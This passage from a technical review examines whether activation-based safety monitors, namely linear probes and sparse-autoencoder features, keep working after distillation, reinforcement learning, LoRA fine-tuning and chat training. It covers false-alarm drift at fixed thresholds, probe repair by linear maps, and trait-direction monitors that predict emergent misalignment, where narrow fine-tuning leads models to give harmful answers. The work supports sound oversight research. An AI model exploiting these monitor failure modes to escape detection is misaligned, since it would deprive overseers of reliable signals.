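Part of the reason is that a class difference can rotate without changing the old probe's scores. Suppose the probe uses only the first of two numbers, so w = (1, 0), and the class means differ by (2, 0) in the base model and by (2, 1.15) in the successor. The direction has rotated by 30°, but the average scores of the two classes still differ by 2. The successor also separates the classes somewhat along the second number, which only a retrained probe can use. This fits the table, where the retrained probe on the successor beats the old probe on the base model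 in all eight cases.

The assumption of round clouds also fails in real models, whose activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Logistic regression adjusts for this, so a probe's weights generally don't point along the difference between the class means. The angle between the old and new mean differences therefore generally differs from the angle between the old probe and the new mean difference. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, while the angles predicted 82% to 86%. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because the study covered only four model families. On the instruction-tuned models, the predictions were too high in some cases and too low in others.

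The angle between the old and new directions is hard to measure because a few coordinates in a language model's activations have enormous values and can dominate the cosine. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out. The estimates became stable only after Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model.

He also checked whether distillation had rotated the safety direction in particular. He built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", whether it is longer than the median, and which half of the prompt groups it belongs to. The safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group-based controls in three families and slightly less in the fourth, while the prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in all four. Distillation therefore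 seems to rotate directions in these models by 30° to 35° whether or not they relate to safety.

### False alarms rose while AUC held

Distillation raised the share of benign but alarming-sounding OR-Bench prompts that the probes flagged at their default threshold from 29–42% to 38–68%. AUC on the same dataset changed by no more than 0.042, so a developer who checked only AUC could have approved a monitor that blocks about two-thirds of such prompts.

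An upward shift common to both classes would produce this result. Tsatsos had not tuned the default threshold to any target error rate, but a carefully chosen threshold can become just as unreliable. When Shire and Kim moved probes with a 1% threshold from a base model to its successor, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons.

Some of the extra flags are correct. In the worst of those comparisons, from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 39.6% to 79.1% as false alarms also rose. Someone who tested the updated monitor only on harmful prompts would have concluded that it had improved.

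### Reinforcement learning and sparse updates

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also applied the base probes to models that other researchers had trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. The AUC changed by at most 0.002, but the activations had hardly changed either. Their cosine similarity with the base model's activations was at least 0.9998, an angle of about one degree, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Almost any probe would still work after so small a change, so he left these models out of the main study.

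Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes models less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared the weights of released models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning, in which the paper includes DPO, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged even after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

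How much the weights change seems to depend mainly on the training text, not the algorithm. Training changes the weights little when the text resembles what the model would write itself. In one test, supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the model itself left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only 6.8% to 7.7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference. Distillation trains a model on another model's text, so it should change most of the weights, which would fit the larger movement that Tsatsos measured.

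These percentages partly reflect rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with so few digits that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), reinforcement learning uses small learning rates to stay stable, and many of its updates fall below this limit. The size of the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning therefore depends on how unchanged weights are counted. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted them with a method designed for bfloat16 and still found more weights unchanged after reinforcement learning (36% to 92%) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.6% to 18.8%).

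Even if few weights change, w·Δx may not be small. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread across nearly every weight matrix and had almost full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions. They could therefore move activations along a probe's weights. Testing the probe itself would show whether they do.

Shire and Kim have more direct evidence, because some of their comparisons follow one model through successive stages of post-training. In OLMo 2, an open 7B model, supervised fine-tuning multiplied the false positive rate at a fixed threshold by 5.9. DPO then multiplied it by 1.05, and the final reinforcement learning stage by 1.06. In Tulu 3, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, the factors for DPO and the final stage were 0.78 and 0.91. OLMo 2's supervised stage also changed the input from raw text to a chat format, so the change in weights doesn't account for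 all of the increase. Still, an anonymous study they describe also found that most of the damage to old probes was present by the end of the supervised stage, in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B.

Ordinary reinforcement learning thus appears to disturb probes less than supervised fine-tuning does, but the evidence covers only a few training recipes. A longer run or unfamiliar training text could move the activations much further.

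### Fine-tuning that broke probes

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports much worse results than those for distilled models. The study fitted four kinds of probe to two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them after twelve kinds of update, in 2,520 comparisons. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, caused a drop that large in about 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was quantised. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70.

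The damage varied with what the probe detected. AUC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the probes for personal information, 36% of those for harmful prompts, 21% of those for high-stakes situations and 8% of those that separated safe from unsafe XSTest prompts. In a small additional test, AUC fell more for probes that read the model's response than for probes that read the prompt (0.082 against 0.030).

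XSTest probes are not always so stable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that small fine-tuning runs on refusals lowered their AUC by roughly 8 to 10 points on Qwen2.5-3B. On Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on 256 examples lowered it by 8.1 points. Tsatsos's original probes still worked after distillation on about 800,000 examples, so the amount of training does not reliably predict whether a probe will keep working either.

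Several differences in design might explain the disagreement. Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* used only the final token of a chat-formatted prompt and included six layers regardless of whether they suited the probe. The final token comes just before the model's answer, so its activations may be the most affected by training that changes how the answer begins. No one has varied these choices one at a time, and until someone does, neither result can replace testing the probe on the model in question.

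In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The study also repaired old probes without labels. It ran the old and new models on the same prompts, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. For all 111 probes that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC back above 0.70. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations on the same prompts.

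Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found faster decay in small models that were still training, with probes falling to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps. An affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the activations, restored the probes in all nine cases, but a rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Two models can therefore differ by much more than a rotation, which is another reason not to rely on an angle.

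### Why a new probe can succeed where the old one fails

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a theorem that helps explain these recoveries. A language model computes its output scores by multiplying the final layer's activation h by a matrix U. Suppose a second model, with activation h′ and matrix U′, gives the same output scores for every input, so that U′h′ = Uh. If the activations span the whole space and neither matrix discards any direction, exactly one invertible matrix M satisfies h′ = Mh. If the outputs also include constant offsets, the relation can include a constant shift:

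h′ = Mh + c

For any linear probe on the first model with weights w and offset b, the probe on the second model with weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and offset b′ = b − w′·c then gives every input the same score.

Applying the original weights to the second model gives a different result:

w·h′ + b = (Mᵀw)·h + w·c + b

The term w·c shifts every score by the same amount, so the original threshold no longer fits. The ranking of examples also changes unless Mᵀw orders them in nearly the same way as w. A probe fitted to one model can therefore fail on another, even if the two models behave identically and contain the same linearly readable information.

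The theorem covers only the final layer of models with equal outputs, though Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for outputs that nearly agree. Fine-tuning is meant to change outputs, and most probes read middle layers, where Lee and Kondor do not expect the relation to be exactly affine. The evidence that linear maps work in middle layers is therefore experimental, though the theorem makes their success less surprising.

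In the same paper, Lee and Kondor used unlabelled alignment to move 11 probes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Mistral-7B, which a different company trained separately. They aligned only the part of the activation that affects at least one of the probes. The AUC fell from 0.976 on Qwen to 0.926 on Mistral for toxicity, and from 0.974 to 0.669 for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Each probe therefore needs its own test, because one probe can transfer well under an alignment that fails for another.

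### Properties that carry over and properties that don't

A probe is more likely to keep working if the base model already represents the property and post-training puts little pressure on it to change. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested this with questions that chat models usually refuse to answer, such as the average IQ of a country's population. They fitted probes to predict a base model's numerical answers from its activations on a neutral sentence naming the country. They then applied the probes to the chat version and compared the predictions with the answers it gave under a jailbreak.

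For many questions about countries and occupations, the transferred probes did about as well as probes fitted to the chat model. They did worse for political figures and invented names, although probes fitted to the chat model often did poorly there too. Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success by correlation, which stays the same if every prediction shifts or stretches by the same amount. Like AUC, correlation can show that the ordering of predictions survived the transfer, but not whether a threshold would still work.

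Refusal is a harder case because post-training creates much of the behaviour. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the refusal direction differed between them and transferred only to a limited extent. The truthfulness direction was very similar in both and could be used on either.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, show that the training method also matters. They trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on responses that reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method related to DPO. The harmful prompts came from the same dataset each time.

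In all three model families, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Training on reasoning produced the most distinct direction. The differences were mostly too large to come from the choice of prompts, because resampling the prompts gave directions with cosines above 0.9, except in some layers of Qwen3-8B.

This is evidence against assuming that a refusal probe will transfer, but it doesn't show that one would fail. Nguyen and colleagues measured angles between directions but did not apply a probe from one model to another, and in Tsatsos's experiments the angle did not predict the loss well. Transfer may also depend on what the probe detects. A prompt can be harmful whether or not the model refuses it, so a probe for harmful prompts may still work after a change in how the model refuses. A probe that predicts refusal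 itself is more likely to fail after such a change.

### Moving a probe to a new model

The angle, the number of changed weights and the amount of training are all unreliable predictors of how well the old probe will work on the new model, so the developer has to test it there. The test needs labelled prompts that the probe was not trained on, preferably from more than one source, and must use the same layer, token positions and rescaling as before. A new chat template or system prompt also changes the activations, so it counts as part of the update.

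The developer should first compare the old probe's AUC on the new model with that of a probe retrained on the new model, both overall and for each kind of prompt. If the two are close, the old direction still works. If the old probe does clearly worse, the developer can switch to the retrained one, or fit a map from new activations to old ones if labels are scarce. If the retrained probe also does badly, a map is unlikely to help, because a linear probe can no longer detect the property at that layer.

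The probe's threshold needs resetting on stored harmless prompts even when the AUC is unchanged. With 1,000 prompts, a threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on only about ten of them, so a set of several thousand gives a more stable threshold. The set should also resemble real traffic, including benign requests that sound dangerous, because a threshold set on ordinary instructions can still flag many of those requests.

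A developer who repairs the probe's ranking still needs to reset its threshold. When Shire and Kim mapped new activations back to the old ones, the AUC stayed high, but with one common type of map the false positive rate at the old threshold missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine base-to-successor comparisons. After resetting the threshold, the developer should measure the share of harmful prompts that the probe now catches, because testing on harmless prompts alone cannot show whether that share has fallen.

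Between full tests, the mean and standard deviation of the stored harmless scores allow a quick check for changes in the false positive rate. Shire and Kim used them to estimate the new rate, flagging 91.8% of the cases in which it had doubled or halved and clearing 89.8% of the others. A rule based on large drops in AUC flagged 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

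## Reusing sparse-autoencoder features after fine-tuning

Replacing a sparse autoencoder takes far more compute and effort than refitting a linear probe, because developers have to train a new dictionary on millions or billions of tokens and then label its features again. They therefore have good reason to keep the old one after fine-tuning. Reuse depends on whether the dictionary still reconstructs the new model's activations, whether a given feature still fires on the same inputs, and whether its label still describes those inputs. Most experiments test only one or two of these separate conditions.

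### How a small movement switches a feature

The public SAEs for Gemma 3 compute each feature in two steps. The encoder first takes a weighted sum of the activation h, much as a linear probe does:

a_i = w_i·(h − b) + c_i

Here w_i is the feature's encoder direction, b is an offset shared by all features, and c_i is the feature's own offset. JumpReLU then compares this sum with the feature's learned threshold τ_i:

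z_i = a_i if a_i > τ_i, and 0 otherwise

If the threshold is 2 and the sum falls from 2.1 to 1.9, the feature's value drops from 2.1 to 0, while a linear probe's score would change by only 0.2.

Features can cross their thresholds even when the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is high. If the cosine is 0.96, the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 of its length, or 28 for an activation of length 100. If a feature's encoder direction has length 1 and points along this perpendicular part, the feature's sum changes by 28. For an unrelated direction in Gemma 3 1B's 1,152 dimensions, the typical change is 28/√1152, or about 0.8, which is still enough to switch a feature near its threshold. If one in 10,000 features crosses in a dictionary of 262,144, about 26 switch. For comparison, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found an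 average of 11.4 active features with an official SAE for this model.

A few very large coordinates can also dominate the raw cosine, as they did in the angles that Tsatsos measured. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied four older language models, including BERT and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two activations that shared only the large coordinate would have a cosine of about 0.99. Cosines computed without that coordinate explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original cosines. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. Centring and rescaling each coordinate largely fixed the problem.

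### Four fine-tuning runs on Gemma 3 1B

Chopra trained a separate copy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The tool-calling run used 50 examples, and the others used 2,000 each. During training, Chopra repeatedly ran held-out texts from the same task through each model and encoded the activations with the original SAEs. The table gives the average cosine similarities between the original and the fully trained model, using the largest dictionary.

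| Task | Raw cosine at layers 7 / 13 / 22 | SAE cosine at layers 7 / 13 / 22 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.992 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.830 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.993 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.909 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.996 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.883 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.995 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.957 / 0.873 |

If all active features were equally strong, an SAE cosine of 0.557 would mean that about 56% of them were still active and other features had replaced the rest. Real features differ in strength, and training can change their strengths, so the cosine reflects both which features are active and how strong they are. Much of the change came early. On MultiNLI, the SAE cosine at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples. The gap between raw and SAE cosines appeared at all three dictionary widths Chopra tested.

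The raw cosine was also a poor guide to which task had changed the features most. At layer 22, tool calling moved the activations slightly more than safety training did (raw cosine 0.976 against 0.980) but changed the SAE features much less (SAE cosine 0.873 against 0.707). The two runs used different test texts, which may explain part of this difference. The results also lack a comparison with random movements of the same size, which would show how much of the fall in SAE cosine comes from the SAE's sensitivity and how much is specific to fine-tuning.

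To find out which features were switching, Chopra subtracted each token's old activation from its new one, removed the average difference, and computed the main directions of the remaining drift. For each direction v_i, Chopra then pushed 500 of the original model's activations along it by one standard deviation:

h̃ = h + (σ_i/√N)·v_i

Here σ_i is the direction's singular value, which measures how much drift lies along it, and N is the number of tokens. Chopra encoded the shifted activations and counted the features that had switched on or off. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the drift, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest reported share was 17% to 33%, so the drift there was spread over many more directions.

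Chopra next selected the directions that switched unusually many features and looked up public descriptions of the ten features each one switched most often. At layer 22, four of the ten features after MultiNLI and five of the twenty after GSM8K related to code, although neither task involves programming. Fine-tuning may therefore disturb features unrelated to its purpose, but these samples are small.

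Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, switched three times as many features at layer 7 (30) as at layer 22 (10). However, the count includes exactly ten features per selected direction, so these totals mean only that three directions qualified at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The method also misses any shift common to all tokens, because Chopra removed the average difference at the start. Such a shift could push many features across their thresholds.

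### Whether the dictionary still reconstructs

Researchers usually measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than using the average for every token.

Early results from 2024 were encouraging. Researchers replaced the middle-layer activations of Mistral-7B's chat model with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On a scale where 100% means no harm and 0% means as much harm as setting the activations to zero, an SAE trained on the base model scored 98.85% and one trained on the chat model scored 99.01%. The base SAE explained less of the variance in the activations, 60.9% compared with 69.2%, so the prediction test was less sensitive to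 the difference between the two SAEs.

Those figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of tokens and are often markers for the start of a text. When the researchers included them, the base SAE explained only 32.2% of the variance. Training it on 5 million tokens beyond the original 800 million raised this to 65.4%. Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights more than usual.

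*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Switching from web text to chat text increased the base SAEs' FVU by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the change in text. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in their pretraining data.

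Reconstruction can also be poor from the start. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, found that the public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explained only about 57% of the variance on their data. They trained a new SAE on the instruct model, and it explained about 90%.

An SAE can reconstruct a changed model's activations well even when the active features are no longer the same. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* shows this for pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. After researchers removed the smallest half of Gemma 3 1B's weights, the official SAE still explained 92% of the variance, but the average number of active features had fallen from 11.4 to 4.5. This may be because a few large coordinates carry most of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct them well while most of its other features are off.

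### Whether the same features still fire

Galichin and colleagues tested this by running identical web text through the base and chat versions of each model. They kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. This ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Their SAEs keep the 100 strongest features for each token, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

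On the same tokens, the SAE's mean squared error in reconstructing the chat activations was 30% to 70% of the mean squared difference between the chat and base activations. The old dictionary therefore described part of the change. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift, and creates few new ones. Their evidence fits that account, but with a ratio of up to 70%, the chat model may also have structure that the dictionary lacks. Large dictionaries can also contain several similar features, so some of the apparent turnover may be features replacing others with nearly the same meaning.

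The changes may be concentrated in a small part of the dictionary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics examples, and the 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. The model's accuracy on mathematics fell quickly when these features were set to zero, but setting random features to zero had little effect. Most random features are inactive on mathematical text, however, which weakens the evidence that these 100 play a special role.

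Before fine-tuning a model, developers may be able to identify some of the features that will change. Zhang and colleagues put worked solutions from the training data into the original model's prompt and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. A developer who relies on particular features could use this method to see which of them might change.

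### Features that only look new

Another approach is to train a dictionary on both models together. A crosscoder takes the activations of the base and chat models on the same text and computes a single list of feature strengths f_j. It then reconstructs each model's activation with its own set of directions:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j·d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j·d_j,chat + b_chat

If a feature's direction is long for the chat model and has almost zero length for the base model, it looks like something that chat training created. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this is often an illusion caused by the standard crosscoder's sparsity penalty:

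Σ f_j·(‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

Suppose a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Keeping a short base direction for it improves the reconstruction a little but adds to the penalty, so training may shrink that direction to zero. The feature then appears to exist only in the chat model.

The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one shared feature or with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. If the concept has strength 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model, the penalty for one shared feature is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The total penalty for two separate features with the same strength is 3 + 3 = 6. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with identical directions.

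To detect both problems, they took each supposedly chat-only feature and looked for the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations, by minimising

Σ‖β·f_j(x)·d_j,chat − h_base(x)‖²

They did the same for the chat model and divided the base value by the chat value. The ratio should be near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. In a standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features were not specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues largely avoided the problem with a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch and does not penalize direction lengths.

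They then added the chat-only features of this second crosscoder to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The half ranked most chat-specific by direction length closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. In the standard crosscoder, direction length did not identify the features that closed most of the gap.

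Even the improved crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs, so its results are compatible with feature drift. About 40% of its chat-only features fired mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. These features may reflect the chat format more than new concepts.

The dictionary can also miss important differences. Over full responses, the part of the activation that Minder and colleagues' crosscoders failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part they reconstructed. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* describes a similar problem in Pythia models. Detectors that test whether a document was in the fine-tuning data worked less well on an SAE's reconstruction. They recovered much of the lost signal from the reconstruction error, which feature readings leave out.

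### Holding features in place during training

Developers who control the fine-tuning can try to limit the drift. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They trained an SAE on the original model's image representations and then fine-tuned the model to classify photographs.

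| Version of CLIP | FVU of the original SAE | Overlap with the original features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Weights averaged with the original's | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Penalty on any movement | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Penalty on feature changes | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the original dictionary's reconstructions were worse than a constant vector. This failure was much more severe than the one in the chat models, though the training methods and kinds of data also differed.

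The penalty λ‖Δr‖² applies to any change Δr in the image representation. It kept the representation almost identical overall and restored the reconstruction, but about a third of the features still changed. A developer who checked only the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which rose from 0.22 to 0.23, would have concluded that the dictionary was intact.

Morelli and colleagues' own method adds two penalties. One is

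‖Δr − W·Δs‖²

where Δs is the change in the feature strengths and W contains the dictionary's directions. It penalises any movement that the SAE's features don't account for. The other penalises features that were inactive on the same image in the original model. Existing features can therefore become stronger or weaker, but new ones cannot easily take their place. The overlap rose to 0.78. Average accuracy on images unlike the training set was 64.6%, compared with 64.5% for the simpler penalty, so the main benefit was control over the features.

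Ning and colleagues applied a related idea to language models that learn a series of tasks. They stored 200 training sequences from each finished task and penalised changes in the features on those sequences. The penalty applies to a_i, the sum before JumpReLU, because z_i is 0 whether an inactive feature's sum is just below the threshold or far below it, so training could push the feature to the edge of firing without changing z_i. The penalty starts only when the sum has moved by more than one standard deviation of its stored values, which leaves the model some freedom to learn.

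When Gemma-2-9B learned eight tasks in sequence without protection, its score on a task fell by an average of 0.185 between learning that task and the end of the sequence. Protection reduced the fall to 0.012. *SAE-FD* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains the model to match the direction and strength of stored features. In Ning and colleagues' test, that method limited the fall to 0.025 but took almost three times as long per training step.

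These results measure how well the model still performs tasks it learned earlier. Ning and colleagues did not test whether the features kept their meaning, and their penalty can't guarantee that they do. The penalty keeps a feature's value stable on stored texts, but the feature could still start firing on other texts.

### Whether the label still fits

Researchers have tested feature labels the least. Zhang and colleagues assume that a feature usually still represents similar concepts after fine-tuning, citing earlier work on Gemma's SAEs. Chopra likewise used descriptions written for the original model.

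In a study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked the features of one base-model SAE by how much more strongly each fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, separately for the base and chat models. Only 5 of the top 64 features were the same. Intervening on the chat model's set affected refusal much more than intervening on the base model's set. Someone who had labelled the features on the base model would probably not have connected most of the chat model's set with harm. Part of the difference may come from the prompt format, because the chat model received its usual template and the base model a plain one.

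A developer can test a feature's old label by running the same varied set of texts through the original and fine-tuned models and collecting the texts that activate the feature most strongly in each. If the label no longer fits the top texts for the fine-tuned model, the feature needs a new label. The top texts show only part of a feature's behaviour, so the developer should also measure its activation on texts already marked as containing the concept, lacking it, or being near misses. This shows whether the feature now misses the concept or also fires on something else, and whether an old threshold for flagging texts still works.

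If many features fail this test, the developer can continue training the old SAE instead of starting again. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2024 to study fine-tuning. They trained an existing SAE further on either the new data or the new model and tracked how each feature changed. The features whose directions changed most are the obvious ones to relabel first, but even a feature whose direction stayed the same needs checking, because it may now activate on different inputs.

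## Following a behaviour across training checkpoints

Testing a probe or feature on the finished model shows whether it still works, but not when during training the behaviour changed. To find that out, developers save checkpoints, copies of the model at intervals during a run, and take the same readings on each one. Readings take much less work than behavioural tests, in which the model writes answers and a person or another model grades them. If the readings change when the behaviour does, a developer could take them every few steps and run the full tests only when they change.

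### Projecting each checkpoint onto fixed directions

The developer first computes a direction for each trait of interest on the starting model, then keeps it fixed for the whole run. The method comes from work on "persona vectors" by Chen and colleagues (2025). As Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the researchers prompt a model to show a trait such as evil, then to show the opposite. A judge model discards responses that are incoherent or don't express the intended trait. The persona vector is the average activation on the remaining evil responses minus the average on the harmless ones.

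In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from seven such directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They averaged the activations at the last token before the model's answer for each set of prompts, took the difference between the two averages and scaled it to length 1. They chose the layer where adding the directions changed the model's responses most without making them incoherent.

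During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint. The prompts cover technical, ethical, emotional and casual topics, plus a few that press the model to agree, and none mentions the traits. Averaging the activations over all the prompts gives h̄(k) for checkpoint k, and h̄(0) for the starting model. The drift along trait direction d_t is

drift_t(k) = d_t·(h̄(k) − h̄(0)) / ‖h̄(0)‖

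If the starting average has length 50 and training moves it by −5 along the harmlessness direction, the drift is −5/50, or −0.1. Without this division, models would be hard to compare, because typical activation length varied about 80-fold among the four models in the study.

The prompts stay the same and the model writes nothing, so any drift comes from the changed weights. For readings on a model's own responses, *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) splits the change in activations into two parts:

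a_θ(x, y_θ) − a₀(x, y₀) = [a₀(x, y_θ) − a₀(x, y₀)] + [a_θ(x, y_θ) − a₀(x, y_θ)]

Here a₀ and a_θ are the activations of the starting and trained models, x is the prompt, and y₀ and y_θ are the two models' responses. The first bracket is the difference between a frozen starting model's activations on the new responses and on the old ones. The second is the difference between the two models' activations on the same new response. A developer who wants to know whether the answers have changed needs the first bracket, which the neutral prompts can't provide.

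### Predicting emergent misalignment

Nghiem and colleagues used the drift to predict emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. At each checkpoint, the model answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that scored below 30, excluding refusals, code and incoherent text. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if its rate exceeded 6%.

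With 72 usable answers, a model meets the threshold if at least five are misaligned. If a model's true rate were exactly 6%, chance would typically move the measured rate by about 2.8 percentage points, so some labels near the threshold are partly due to chance.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA on seven datasets. They fitted the monitors on 624 checkpoints from four of these datasets (insecure code, a mixture with some harmful requests, bad medical advice and school mathematics). For each model, they trained a regressor to predict the misalignment rate from the seven drift values. The 468 test checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, came from the other three datasets (number sequences, risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice).

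They compared ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs, with random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees. They also tried other inputs, including an evil persona vector that they rebuilt from Chen and colleagues' prompts. A monitor flagged a checkpoint if its predicted rate exceeded 6%.

| Input | Regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUC |
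|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait directions | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven trait directions | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Evil persona vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Evil persona vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Size of the activation change | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
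| SAE with 256 features | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| SAE with 256 features | Gradient boosting | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The best monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints and flagged five safe ones. With ridge regression, the single persona vector flagged nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the best monitor, but it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones.

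The SAE result is weaker evidence against SAE features than it looks. With gradient boosting, the SAE ranked checkpoints almost as well as the trait directions did, but its predicted rates were too low for the 6% threshold. The study also did not test a full-sized SAE. The one it used had 256 features for activations of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, far fewer features than Google's public SAEs have, and was trained in a few seconds.

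The monitor's accuracy depended on which directions it used. With seven directions for unrelated qualities such as formality and humour, it missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions it missed 43.9%. Using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility gave the same number of errors as using all seven traits, and using honesty alone missed only 2.8%. The traits that mattered most also differed between models. A fall in the "honesty" reading is therefore a useful warning sign, but not good evidence that the model has become less honest in particular.

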